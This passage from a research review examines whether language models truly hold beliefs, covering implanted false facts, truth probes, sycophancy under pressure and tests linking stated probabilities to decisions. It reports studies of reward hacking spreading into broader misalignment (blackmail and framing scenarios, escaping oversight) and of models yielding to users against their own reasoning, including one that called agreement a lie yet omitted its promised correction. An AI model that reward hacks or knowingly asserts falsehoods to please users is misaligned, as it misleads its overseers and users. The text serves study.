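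This is good evidence that playing a character differs from what happens in SDF models, which mostly held their position through four turns of debate. It is weaker evidence against pretence in general, because nobody had told the characters which claims to defend, whereas the honey model had clear instructions to treat one claim as true. This difference might also explain why Slocum and colleagues found that prompted facts usually passed a standard truth probe. Their prompts stated each false fact and argued for it, while Sturgeon and colleagues described a character and left the model to infer the character's beliefs.

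More intensive training made role-play look more like belief. One method trained the model to prefer answers that fitted a written account of the character's outlook, then trained it on the character's descriptions of itself. The resulting models defended the character's false beliefs 62% of the time. Sturgeon and colleagues compared them with models showing emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving bad medical advice, causes bad behaviour in many other areas. The misaligned models defended false claims slightly less often, 56% of the time, but probe readings of their activations had shifted further, by 0.28 for false statements that denied or excused historical atrocities.

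### Later learning as a test of belief

Another way to test an implanted belief is to train the model on something else and see whether the belief affects what it learns. Jose and Stastny did this in *Shallow Beliefs*, using reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in a task instead of doing it. Models that learn to reward hack often become misaligned in other ways, such as cooperating with malicious users or trying to escape oversight.

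Developers can reduce this spread with inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to hack, but does not become much more misaligned in general. If the model really believed that reward hacking was acceptable, the belief should have the same effect without the instruction.

Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents, or 200 million tokens, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web documents. The synthetic documents presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws. The researchers then ran eleven tests for this belief, most of them adapted from Slocum and colleagues. In one, an engineer asked which professional certificates to get for a career in AI safety, and a judge checked whether the answer assumed the documents were true. The trained model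 expressed the belief significantly more often than the original in direct questions, related tasks, adversarial prompts and debates. It also responded more favourably to examples of reward hacking from its own later training.

Next, the researchers trained the models on 103 coding problems with exploitable scoring, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. They repeated this four times with the SDF model and five times with the original. In the runs they compared, both kinds of model ended up reward hacking almost every time. The researchers then calculated a misalignment score from ten measures. Eight were ratings of conversations with an automated auditor, and two came from scenarios in which the model could blackmail someone or frame a colleague.

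The four SDF runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five runs without SDF scored between 0.25 and 0.36. If SDF had no effect, the four highest scores would all fall in the SDF group by chance about 0.8% of the time, since that is one of 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five. The documents seem to have made the model worse rather than protecting it.

Part of the gap existed before reinforcement learning began. SDF alone had raised the score in the blackmail scenario from about 0 to about 0.9, which adds roughly 0.09 to an average of ten measures. Critics have also called that scenario unrealistic. Without it, the average scores were as follows.

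| Model | Before reinforcement learning | After learning to reward hack |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.265 | 0.298 |
| SDF | 0.298 | 0.432 |

The SDF model's score rose by 0.134 and the original model's by 0.033. When the researchers trained the SDF model on a version of the problems with the flaws fixed, its score reached only 0.334, so most of the 0.134 increase came from learning to reward hack rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

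The comparison with inoculation prompting may make the prompts look more effective than they are. *Conditional Misalignment* found that models trained with this method can seem well behaved on standard tests but misbehave again when a question contains cues from their training. If that happened here, the prompts' advantage over the documents would be smaller, but this would not explain why the documents made matters worse.

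### Adding an association and overriding one

A possible explanation is that SDF has no effect on later learning. To check, Jose and Stastny trained another copy of the model on about 19,000 documents that linked reward hacking to consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make an action right or wrong. Learning to reward hack did not noticeably change how often the original model gave consequentialist reasons, but it made the copy trained on these documents significantly more consequentialist.

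Jose and Stastny conclude that SDF can add a new association but cannot, with this much training, override an old one of similar depth. Pretraining had presumably already linked reward hacking with bad behaviour, using hundreds of billions of tokens or more. On this account, the documents changed what the model said about reward hacking without breaking that link. They acknowledge that the distinction between adding and overriding is a simplification, since the documents in the main experiment also added a new link between reward hacking and being helpful. They tested only one model on one set of problems.

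They also suggest that the documents may have strengthened the old link. This could happen if a model learns which ideas occur together better than it learns what a text asserts about them, and there is separate evidence that models sometimes do. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents reporting six invented claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Each document began and ended with a notice that the story was fabricated. After training, the large open model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B expressed the claims 88.6% of the time, up from 2.5%. This was almost as often as when the notices were missing (92.4%). When the researchers put the same documents in the model's context window instead of training it on them, it expressed the claims only 15.3% of the time.

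The rate depended heavily on how the denial was worded. It was 0% for one claim and 7% for another when documents put the denial in the same sentence as the claim, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold". Still, a careful reader would not come to believe a story from documents that repeatedly warn against it. An implanted claim may therefore pass many tests of belief even though the model's learning it depended little on whether the documents presented it as true. This counts against calling it a belief on the criterion of truth-directedness, which tests of generality and robustness do not measure.

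It is less clear that the SDF model in *Shallow Beliefs* had no belief about reward hacking. The sample document that Jose and Stastny publish is a magazine article dated 2035 that praises systems that find loopholes and tell their developers about them. The coding problems rewarded exploiting a loophole without telling anyone, and a model could believe everything in the article and still regard that as misconduct. The model's kinder view of its own reward hacking is some evidence against this reading, but the model could have become more approving and still disapproved overall.

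The implanted belief was also partly about values. Slocum and colleagues had tested isolated facts and left beliefs about values for later research, so the failure may not extend to a factual claim, such as one about oven temperatures. Later training also adjusts a model's weights without requiring it to reason from what it believes, and the side effects may depend on associations that the model would reject if asked. Similarly, someone who has stopped believing that gambling is sinful may still feel like a sinner after placing a bet.

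The experiment does show that the earlier measures cannot predict every effect a belief might be expected to have. A researcher who had seen only the eleven tests would probably have expected the documents to protect the model.

### A model that accepts whatever is in the tag

Sutradhar and Roger trained one model to believe whatever fact its prompt contains, a method they call prompt-conditioned SDF. Before each training document, they put a special tag containing the fact that the document assumed. Some of the facts were true, so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. The training data also included ordinary requests whose tag was empty or contained an irrelevant fact, to teach the model to ignore such facts.

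The belief rate is the share of responses that act on the fact and never mention the tag or the prompt, even in the model's reasoning. The rise from 0.09 to 0.86 on simple questions came mostly from the first hundred training facts, which took Qwen3-8B to 0.65. This suggests that the model quickly learned a general habit of going along with the tag.

The habit transferred less well to false claims from two public datasets, where the rate was only about 0.16 after 100 training facts and about 0.6 after 4,000. Part of the early success therefore seems to have depended on the new facts resembling the training facts, since the same language model had written both.

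The trained model gave way to a user's objections more often than ordinary SDF models did. It also did worse on questions that assumed the true fact, such as one about ferry routes in New York when the tag placed the city in the Himalayas. But it was less inclined to treat invented minerals and rivers as real, giving them an average probability of 0.116, compared with 0.343 after ordinary SDF.

The evidence from activations seems stronger. Just after the trained model read a false fact in the tag, the Jacobian lens showed an average of 0.013 falsity words, about the same as for a true fact (0.010) and far below the original model's 0.534 for false facts. Refitting the lens to each trained model gave similar results, so the low count was not simply caused by the original lens failing on trained models.

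A further check complicates this. Sutradhar and Roger took another set of false statements and placed each one in the prompt either inside the tag or without it, with these average counts of falsity words:

| Model | Inside the tag | Without the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.46 | 1.74 |
| Trained | 0.00 to 0.01 | 0.31 to 0.34 |

Training had weakened the model's reaction to falsehoods throughout the prompt, and the tag removed almost all of the remaining reaction. The low counts show that the model was not registering the tagged facts as false, but also that its reaction to a statement depended on both the tag and whether the statement was true.

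This could mean that the model was assuming the fact rather than believing it, since people can also assume something during a task without constantly reminding themselves that it is false. Or the tag might work like a source that the model trusts completely. The model stops asserting the fact once the tag is gone, whereas a person who trusted an encyclopedia that much would still believe its contents after closing it. This difference is only weak evidence against belief, because a model keeps nothing from a prompt that has been removed. A better objection to the trusted-source interpretation is that a reader with ordinary knowledge of geography would notice something wrong with an encyclopedia that put New York in the Himalayas.

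### Why training against a measure weakens it

The trained model still sometimes wrote that "the provided facts" supported its answer, so Sutradhar and Roger added a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded it for acting on the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt. This reward almost exactly matches their definition of the belief rate, which rose. The share of conversations in which the model held on to the fact through two objections also rose, from 47% to 55%. They warn that the model may only have learned to stop mentioning the tag, without believing the fact any more than before.

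A simple calculation shows what such training does to the evidence. Suppose a researcher thinks a model is equally likely to believe a fact or to be playing along, and that believers keep quiet about the prompt 90% of the time and pretenders 10% of the time. If the model keeps quiet, the probability that it believes the fact is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

Now suppose training has rewarded silence, so that pretenders also keep quiet 90% of the time. Silence then leaves the probability at 0.5, where it began. The score has gone up because pretenders now pass, but it no longer helps to tell the two apart.

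Some of Sutradhar and Roger's unsuccessful runs show this. One early reward gave credit to answers that referred to the prompt indirectly. The belief rate reached 0.95, but on direct questions 78 to 93% of the answers that agreed with the fact still cited the prompt. In another run, with a higher learning rate, the model reached a belief rate of 1.0 by writing almost no reasoning, which left it little room to mention the tag.

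The Jacobian lens is more trustworthy here because the reward did not depend on it. After reinforcement learning, the model was less likely to retain facts that produced more falsity words (rank correlation −0.37). The correlation was near zero beforehand (+0.03). The lens may therefore be better at distinguishing models that reject false facts from models that accept them than at showing which facts a particular model holds firmly.

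A milder version of the problem affects research that never trains models on a test. Slocum and colleagues tried several versions of each implanting method and reported the one that worked best, which favours methods that score well for whatever reason. Tests based on later learning are harder to influence this way, because a researcher can choose what to teach the model after the implanting is finished. They would lose that advantage if researchers began choosing the implanting documents by how well those documents protected models from emergent misalignment.

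## Facts learned in ordinary training: consistency with related facts and resistance to pressure

Researchers know exactly what a model read about a fact they implanted, but nobody has such a record for facts it learned in ordinary training. Researchers have therefore often judged how firmly a model holds these facts by repeating a question and counting the matching answers. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show that a model can pass this test and still be easily swayed. They found 995 questions that Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, answered correctly in 30 out of 30 samples. They then asked the questions again after showing the model invented answers, attributed to other AI systems, that all made the same plausible mistake. The model's accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%.

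When asked for the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, the model always named Marcelo Viana until its supposed peers all named Jacob Palis. Xu and colleagues suspect that many correct answers are isolated memories, and that a model's answer resists pressure better when the model has also learned related facts. This applies the integration criterion to facts learned in ordinary training rather than implanted ones.

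### Scoring a fact by its neighbours

To test this idea, they assembled 2,000 questions about science, the arts, social science and sport, and had a language model write further questions about each correct answer. One question was which queen founded the Queen's Medical Center in Hawaii with King Kamehameha IV in 1859. The answer is Queen Emma, so one neighbouring question was whether Emma is remembered as the founder of a hospital in Hawaii. Some neighbours are yes-or-no questions about an attribute of the answer, like this one, or about something that follows from it. The rest are multiple-choice questions that set the right answer among similar ones.

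Every neighbour had to name its subject explicitly, so that a model could answer it without the original question. A model that was not given the expected answer had to answer it correctly, another model checked it with a web search, and at least two of three human experts had to approve it. On average, about eight neighbours per fact passed these checks.

The neighbour-consistency score of a fact with *m* neighbours is

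*S* = *p*\* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₘ)^(1/*m*),

where *p*\* is the share of samples in which the model answers the original question correctly, and each *pᵢ* is the same share for one neighbour. Suppose a model names Queen Emma every time and has four neighbours, which it gets right in 10, 10, 9 and 2 samples out of 10. The score is then 1 × (1 × 1 × 0.9 × 0.2)^(1/4), or about 0.65. The ordinary average of the four shares would be 0.78. Multiplying them penalises a weak neighbour more heavily, and a neighbour that the model never gets right brings the whole score to zero.

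Despite its name, the score measures whether the neighbouring answers are correct, not whether they agree with one another. A model with a mistaken but coherent picture of Hawaiian history would score zero. The scale is also hard to interpret. Xu and colleagues reason that a model with only an isolated memory would rarely get all the neighbours right. If it guessed at eight yes-or-no questions, its chance of doing so would be only 1/256, but the score takes the eighth root of this, which is 0.5. The score can rank facts from less to more connected, but it is not the probability that the model believes them.

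### Pressure from peers and from authorities

Xu and colleagues then tested facts under two kinds of pressure. For each question, they chose a tempting wrong answer, such as Leibniz when the right answer was Newton. In the peer test, other AI systems either gave the wrong answer or only discussed true facts about it. In the authority test, the misleading material came from a source of low, medium or high credibility, ranging from a conspiracy forum post to a biography in the journal *Nature*. Some versions of this material made false claims, while others contained only true statements about the wrong person or thing.

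They looked only at facts that the model had answered correctly in every sample, and compared the 35% with the highest neighbour scores with the 35% with the lowest. These are the percentage falls in accuracy after a single piece of misleading context:

| Model | Peers, low-scoring facts | Peers, high-scoring facts | Authority, low-scoring facts | Authority, high-scoring facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
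| Qwen2.5-32B | 25.7 | 16.0 | 20.5 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 28.8 | 17.6 | 24.3 | 14.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 22.6 | 11.3 | 22.1 | 12.3 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 28.3 | 18.7 | 19.3 | 11.8 |

The neighbour score therefore measures something that repeating the question misses. The gap between high- and low-scoring facts showed no clear trend with size in Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. When its peers unanimously gave a wrong answer, Qwen3-30B kept 81% accuracy on high-scoring facts and 62% on low-scoring ones, and a single peer with the right answer raised accuracy markedly in both groups. Solomon Asch found that a lone dissenter had the same effect in his experiments on human conformity. Both the 81% and the 62% are far above the 33.8% that the same model scored against unanimous peers in the first experiment, so the size of the drop in accuracy probably depends a good deal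 on the prompt and the choice of questions.

It is less clear that connections to other facts protect a belief. A language model rated the questions for popularity from 1 to 10, and the median rating was about 7 for the high-scoring facts and about 4 for the low-scoring ones. Popular facts appear more often in training data, which could make a model's beliefs about them both firmer and better connected without one causing the other. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare facts of equal popularity.

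### Training a model to hold its answer

Xu and colleagues also tried to make new knowledge less brittle. They took 100 facts that Qwen2.5-32B had got wrong and taught it the answers with thousands of paraphrased questions. They then made two copies of the trained model. The first copy, which stayed fixed, saw a question *x* alone. The second saw the same question after a passage *c*, which was either about neighbouring facts or ordinary web text. Training adjusted the second copy to reduce

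Σ *P*₁(*y* | *x*) ln [*P*₁(*y* | *x*) / *P*₂(*y* | *c*, *x*)],

where the sum runs over possible outputs *y*, and *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the probabilities that the two copies give them. The sum is zero when the passage makes no difference.

The resulting model answered 93.0% of the new questions correctly, about the same as the model trained on paraphrases alone (92.4%). Under pressure it averaged 60.6%, compared with 30.9% for the paraphrase-only model and 33.4% for the model trained on questions with supporting evidence. Xu and colleagues describe brittleness as falling by about 30%, which roughly matches the gap in percentage points.

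This large gain in stability may not be an improvement in belief. None of the training passages gave the model a good reason to change its answer, so it may simply have learned to disregard whatever comes before a question. A model trained this way might resist a true correction as well as a fabricated consensus. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the method could make a model keep its errors despite corrective evidence, but they tested it only with misleading material.

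### Invented claims and familiar fiction

Context can also change what a model treats as true without contradicting anything the model learned in training. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, compared two kinds of statement that are neither true nor false of the real world. Some came from well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean." Others used invented names that should not appear in any model's training data, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates."

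The study tested 21 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on city locations, medical treatments and word definitions. The behavioural test put 100 fictional or invented statements before a true one and asked whether that last statement was true, false or neither. The retraction rate is the share of true statements that a model accepted without the context but no longer called true with it. For cities, the median rate was 0.27 after fictional statements and 0.51 or 0.53 after invented ones, depending on whether the made-up names imitated the spelling of real or fictional names. For definitions, it was 0.34 after fictional statements and 0.49 or 0.67 after invented ones. The pattern was weaker for medical treatments.

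These rates are surprisingly high, but part of the effect may come from the form of the question. A switch to "neither true nor false" counted as a retraction, and after a hundred unverifiable sentences, a model may answer as if the questions were about an imaginary world.

The effects were much smaller in the activations. Dies and colleagues retrained a truth probe with either the fictional or the invented statements labelled as true, and counted how many true statements fell on the wrong side of its boundary. The rates stayed below 0.02 for cities, 0.04 for medicine and 0.08 for definitions, and invented statements did not always disrupt the probe more than fictional ones. This test changes only the probe, so it shows how the model's activations for different statements are arranged, not whether exposure to nonsense alters them. The retracted statements fit Xu and colleagues' description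 of poorly connected facts, since many involved rare words, technical terms or ambiguous names such as Lima, Ohio.

### The reversal curse

An older result suggested that models fail to connect even two statements of the same fact. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues reported that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often could not answer the reverse question, a failure they called the reversal curse. For example, after learning that Daphne Barrington, an invented celebrity, directed *A Journey through Time*, the model could not say who had directed that film. The reversal curse concerns only reversals that follow from the original statement, and *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping A and B does not always produce one.

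Later work attributes much of the failure to how models learn. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that training in one direction leaves the weights needed for the other direction at zero. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) conjectures that a model represents an entity one way when it is the subject of a sentence and another way when it is the thing to predict, and fails to link the two.

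*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found that hiding parts of the training sentences and having the model fill them in raised accuracy on reversed questions about fictional celebrities from near zero to 45% in one kind of model and 86% in another. Accuracy rose only if the model sometimes had to predict the missing A. The trained models' internal representations of a fact and its reverse were far apart, as if the two were stored as separate entries. Correct answers in both directions are therefore weaker evidence of a single connected belief than they seem.

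Reasoning before answering also helps models recall facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models and found that reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that a model had encoded but could not produce directly, with especially large gains on reversed questions and obscure facts. A model that fails a reversed question may therefore have encoded the fact but be unable to recall it.

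### Whether leading models give in to users

The models that Xu and colleagues tested were open and fairly small, but leading models from 2026 also abandon correct answers. In *SPINE* (2026), Tang, Wei and colleagues had a language model play a stubborn, mistaken user who argued for up to 25 turns and adapted each challenge to the last reply. On 100 questions with a false assumption built in, these were the shares in which the model ended up asserting the falsehood as its own view:

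| Model | Within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% |

The figures include the 2 to 8% of questions on which a model did not initially give the correction. Claude Sonnet 5 also played the user and judged the replies, though a human annotator agreed with 86% of a sample of its verdicts on these questions. Facts implanted by SDF mostly survived a shorter debate, so resistance to argument is not unique to facts learned in ordinary training.

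Counting only the right answers a model abandons can be misleading, because a challenge may also lead it to correct mistakes. Suppose a model is right on a share *a* of questions, and a challenge makes it abandon a share *k* of its right answers and correct a share *c* of its wrong ones. Accuracy changes by (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*, so the challenge helps only if *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*), as *Room to Reconsider* (2026) shows. Aamir and Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, found that two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters abandoned about 42% of right answers and corrected about 13% of wrong ones. A challenge would therefore help those models only if they had been right less than about 24% of the time. But *Room to Reconsider* found that letting models write a full reply raised the correction rate by 6 to 31 percentage points and changed the rate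 of abandoning right answers far less. Tests that allow only a letter answer therefore make models look less responsive to good challenges than they are.

### Shallow belief, deference or politeness

A model that gives in to pressure may have held the fact only weakly. Or it may have held the fact firmly but treated the user's claim as evidence, or gone along with the user while still believing the original answer. Only the first case shows that the belief was shallow.

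How firmly a model holds an answer does seem to affect whether it keeps that answer under pressure. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) found that after "Are you sure?", post-trained models abandoned more than half of their loosely held correct answers, but between 6 and 52% of the most firmly held fifth. When the user replied with a specific wrong answer, firmness made almost no difference for some models. OLMo-2 changed all of its firmest answers, although the same sentence rarely changed such answers when it came with the original question. Weak belief cannot explain that difference, because the fact and the user's claim were the same in both cases.

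Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested deference in GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They took multiple-choice questions that the models could answer, added a sentence supporting a wrong answer, and varied the sentence's stated source. The models followed experts, textbooks and lookup tools far more often than they followed the user, and they followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. They adopted the user's mistake about as often when the prompt said that only an independent grader would see the answer, and a separate task showed that they had understood who would read it. This is good evidence that, for a single claim, deference to testimony influences the models' answers more than a wish to please does.

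Deference of this kind can be excessive, but a model that resists pressure is not necessarily better at judging evidence. In a comparison that included both helpful and misleading suggestions, Opus 5 adopted only 21% of suggestions from users and 27% of those from a credible source. For Sonnet 5 the rates were 78% and 98%. In each of two small open models, Shapira and colleagues also set to zero 1,000 weights that supported agreement with mistaken users. The models then gave in to users less often, but also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources.

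Long arguments may work differently. Tang and colleagues found that emotional appeals weakened a model's position in 44.3% of the turns that used them, about twice as often as appeals to logic, although emotional appeals contain little evidence. When the models gave in on factual questions, their written reasoning still contained the correct position in 50 to 83% of the cases examined. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that traffic lights detect cars by their metal, not their weight, then gave in on the twelfth turn. Its written reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a corrective note, but the note was missing from the reply.

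Written reasoning does not settle the matter, however. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) challenged Qwen3-32B eight times on each of 700 general-knowledge questions. When the model first switched to a wrong answer, its reasoning still reached the right one in 50.7% of cases, compared with 12.8% when its reasoning mode was off. They conclude that reasoning creates the gap between what the model works out and what it says. But the percentages correspond to about 34 of 67 switches with reasoning mode on and 23 of 179 with it off. Most of the difference therefore comes from a fall in the number of switches where the reasoning did not reach the right answer, from about 156 to 33. The mismatch may also be a slip in producing the answer rather than politeness.

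There is some evidence that models yield to social pressure on questions with no correct answer. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) told each model that it preferred an apple to a banana as a room decoration and that its colleagues preferred the banana. Four of the six models voted with their colleagues more often when the ballot carried their names than when it was anonymous. This is compatible with the private-grader result, since a model may defer to colleagues on matters of taste and still answer factual questions the same way for every audience.

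An experiment that varied all of these conditions together could separate the three explanations, which make different predictions:

| What the researcher varies or measures | Shallow belief | Deference to testimony | Politeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour score, at equal popularity | Gives in less on high-scoring facts | Smaller effect | Little effect |
| Reliability of the source | Little effect | Gives in more to reliable sources | Little effect |
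| Whether the user sees the answer | Little effect | Little effect | Gives in less in private |
| A later decision that depends on the fact | Varies with the wording | Fits the new answer | Fits the old answer |

The researcher would have to put the later decision in the same conversation but hide it from the user, whose pressure might otherwise still affect it. The experiment should also include questions that the model first gets wrong, to identify models that keep their answers even when they are wrong.

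One of Xu and colleagues' conditions comes close to isolating shallow belief, because the peers only mention true facts about the wrong answer and never recommend it. In a published case, a model that had always named Queen Emma as the hospital's founder switched to Queen Victoria after reading a single exchange confirming that Victoria had reigned over the United Kingdom. The exchange contained no claim about the hospital to defer to and no opinion to agree with, although the model might have taken it as a hint. The same model had also denied that Emma was remembered for founding a hospital in Hawaii.

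Even a full experiment might not completely separate shallow belief from deference, because someone who knows little about a subject has good reason to defer. A model that knows little about Hawaiian history should give a textbook more weight than a model that knows the subject well, though how much more depends on the evidence behind each view.

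## Predicting decisions from a single degree of belief

Suppose a model tells a doctor that a patient has a 30% chance of kidney disease. If the clinic screens anyone whose chance is at least 20%, the model should recommend screening. If it advises against screening, its stated estimate is not guiding its advice and so fails the criterion of use. Herrmann and Levinstein applied this criterion to representations inside a model, while Smolin and Wilder apply it to behaviour alone. They ask a model many questions about the same uncertain event, infer one hidden number from some of the answers, and check whether that number predicts the remaining answers.

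### Sixteen prompts about one case

The cases come from three domains, with 500 in each. In the first, the model reads a short profile of a participant in a US health survey, such as a 70-year-old man without diabetes or high blood pressure, and judges whether the participant has chronic kidney disease. The second is Werewolf, a party game in which most players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf. The model reads the transcript of a game between leading language models, as an innocent player would see it, and judges whether a particular player is a werewolf. In the third, the model reads what two groups of people saw in a social science experiment and forecasts whether the first group's average response was higher than the second's.

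Each model answered 16 separate prompts about each case. Three were questions about how likely the event was, each with a different answer format: a number between 0 and 1, five options from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or five ranges of probability. The other 13 required a decision. One of these was a question with no rule, such as whether to screen the patient. The remaining 12 included a rule in one of three wordings, with four versions of each.

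The first wording gives a probability threshold of 5%, 10%, 20% or 33.3%. The second offers a bet that wins *r* points if the event is real and loses one point if it is not. The third sets the penalty for missing a real case at *r* times the penalty for a false alarm. Someone with a degree of belief *z* expects to gain from the bet when *rz* is greater than 1 − *z*, that is, when *z* is greater than 1/(*r* + 1). Setting *r* to 19, 9, 4 or 2 gives the same four thresholds, and the same calculation works for the penalties. A model with a degree of belief of 0.30 that a patient has kidney disease should decide as follows.

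| Wording of the rule | Equivalent to a 20% threshold | Equivalent to a 33.3% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Screen if the probability reaches the threshold | 30% is above 20%, so screen | 30% is below 33.3%, so do not screen |
| Bet that wins 4 points (or 2) and loses 1 | Expected gain of 0.5 points, so accept | Expected loss of 0.1 points, so decline |
| A missed case costs 4 times (or twice) as much as a false alarm | Not screening costs 1.2 and screening 0.7, so screen | Not screening costs 0.6 and screening 0.7, so do not screen |

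### Why the link between belief and action needs limits

One number can reproduce any behaviour if researchers can decode it however they like. For example, 13 yes-or-no decisions have 2¹³, or 8,192, possible patterns. Researchers could number the patterns, give each patient the number of the pattern the model produced, and recover all 13 decisions perfectly, even though the number would have nothing to do with how likely the patient was to have kidney disease.

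Smolin and Wilder therefore require that a higher degree of belief always make the model more likely to act. When they test whether predictions carry over to new wordings, they use a single formula for all 12 decisions that state a rule. If the odds of a probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), the formula amounts to

odds of acting = *c* × (odds of *z* / odds of *τ*)^*β*,

where *τ* is the threshold implied by the prompt, *c* is a general leaning towards acting, and *β* measures how sharply the model's choices change around the threshold. Suppose *c* is 1 and *z* is 0.30. With *β* at 10, the model acts 99.5% of the time at a 20% threshold and 18% of the time at 33.3%. With *β* at 2, it acts 75% and 42% of the time, so its decisions still depend on its belief, but loosely.

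In their main analysis, they fit a separate leaning and sharpness to each of the 13 decisions to find the model's actual threshold, rather than assuming that it follows the one it was given. They treat the stated probability as a noisy reading that equals *z* on average, which ties *z* to the ordinary probability scale. After fitting the formulas on one set of cases, they infer *z* for each new case from some of the model's answers and use it to predict the rest.

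Smolin and Wilder also tried adding a second hidden number for each case and replacing the formula with more flexible curves. Neither change noticeably improved the predictions. This is good evidence that one number is enough for these tasks, since a second tendency that varied from case to case should have improved the fit.

### How well one number predicts

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. They predicted all 13 decisions from the three probability answers, and then the probability answers from the decisions. They scored the predictions by concordance, which is how often a prediction correctly orders two cases that the model answered differently. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the hidden number explained 60 to 90% of the variation in their answers. Less capable models scored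 much lower, and the ranking roughly followed a general index of model capability.

A stricter test is to predict a kind of decision not used in the fitting. The researchers fitted the formula on two of the three wordings and predicted the third, did the same with domains, and then changed both at once. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the decisions almost perfectly and explained about 60 to 80% of the variation. These predictions used the model's other decisions about the same case. Predictions from its probability answers gave similar results, but explained less of the variation when Werewolf was the new domain. Predictions for weaker models lost much more accuracy in new settings.

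The most useful practical result may be that researchers rarely need all 16 prompts. In the best models, one stated probability gave over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance obtained from all the other answers. This partly answers the worry that a model's stated confidence is just text, unconnected to what the model does. In weak models, a stated probability was a much poorer substitute for the other answers.

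The high scores do not show that a single stored estimate guides every answer. Each prompt told the model to reason before answering, so a strong model could work out a new estimate each time and compare it with the rule. The scores would then show that separate calculations reach similar results, which we would expect both from someone with a settled view of the evidence and from a careful reader who forms a view only when asked.

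The comparison between models is limited because the researchers kept only cases in which all 16 answers followed the required format. This removed 37% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B and 19% for Gemma 3 4B. If those were the hardest cases for these two models, their scores are too high. The stated thresholds also go no higher than a third, so the experiment provides little evidence about decisions that require near certainty, such as whether to operate.

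### Wording effects and bets

Smolin and Wilder compared the threshold stated in each prompt with the one implied by the model's choices. GPT-5.6 Terra followed its instructions most closely, followed by Qwen3 32B and then Gemma 3 4B. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to act under an equivalent rule worded differently. Such a model might screen a patient with a 30% chance of disease under a 20% threshold but refuse a bet on the disease at 4:1. A single degree of belief could still predict both answers, although they look contradictory, if the model reliably accepted that bet only when the chance was at least, say, 40%.

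They conclude that even weaker models can usefully be described as having degrees of belief, but that these may not take the form of probabilities. This seems to describe the data correctly. The conclusion also makes the criterion of use easier to meet, because a model passes if its actions rise and fall with a hidden number, even if it acts at the wrong threshold. Refusing a favourable bet is not always a mistake, since someone who dislikes risk may refuse one while holding a coherent belief.

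Earlier studies compared answers more directly and found more disagreement. *Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another* paired questions about opinions, values and theories with questions about what to do in matching situations, and found that the answers often conflicted. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested whether models bet in the same direction as their stated beliefs, and concluded that models' actions often don't match their confidence. A model with an unusual attitude to bets would do badly on such a test even if its choices depended closely on its beliefs.

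Models also use their confidence poorly when deciding whether to answer. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses four, and not answering scores zero, a model should answer only when it is more than 80% confident. A model that answers at 60% loses a point on average. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models kept answering when penalties were high, although their stated confidence was often informative. They would have lost much less if that stated confidence had determined when they answered.

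This could be a fault in the models' decision rule rather than in their beliefs. Developers mostly train and rank models in ways that reward answering, and the resulting habit of answering may override a penalty in the prompt. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, separated confidence from decision by having four non-reasoning models answer a question, report their confidence, and then decide whether to give the answer to a user. Their confidence was more closely related to that decision than to whether the answer was right. The two findings are compatible, because a model can be readier to answer when it is more confident and still barely adjust to the size of the penalty. Kumaran's result is better evidence that the models meet the criterion of use than that they meet the criterion of truth-directedness.

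### Whether the stated probability leaves something out

Smolin and Wilder took the idea of restricting the link between belief and action from an earlier paper that Wilder also worked on. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked whether a model's decisions could have come from a roughly rational agent that believed the probability the model had stated. Such an agent picks a probability *q* for each action so as to maximise

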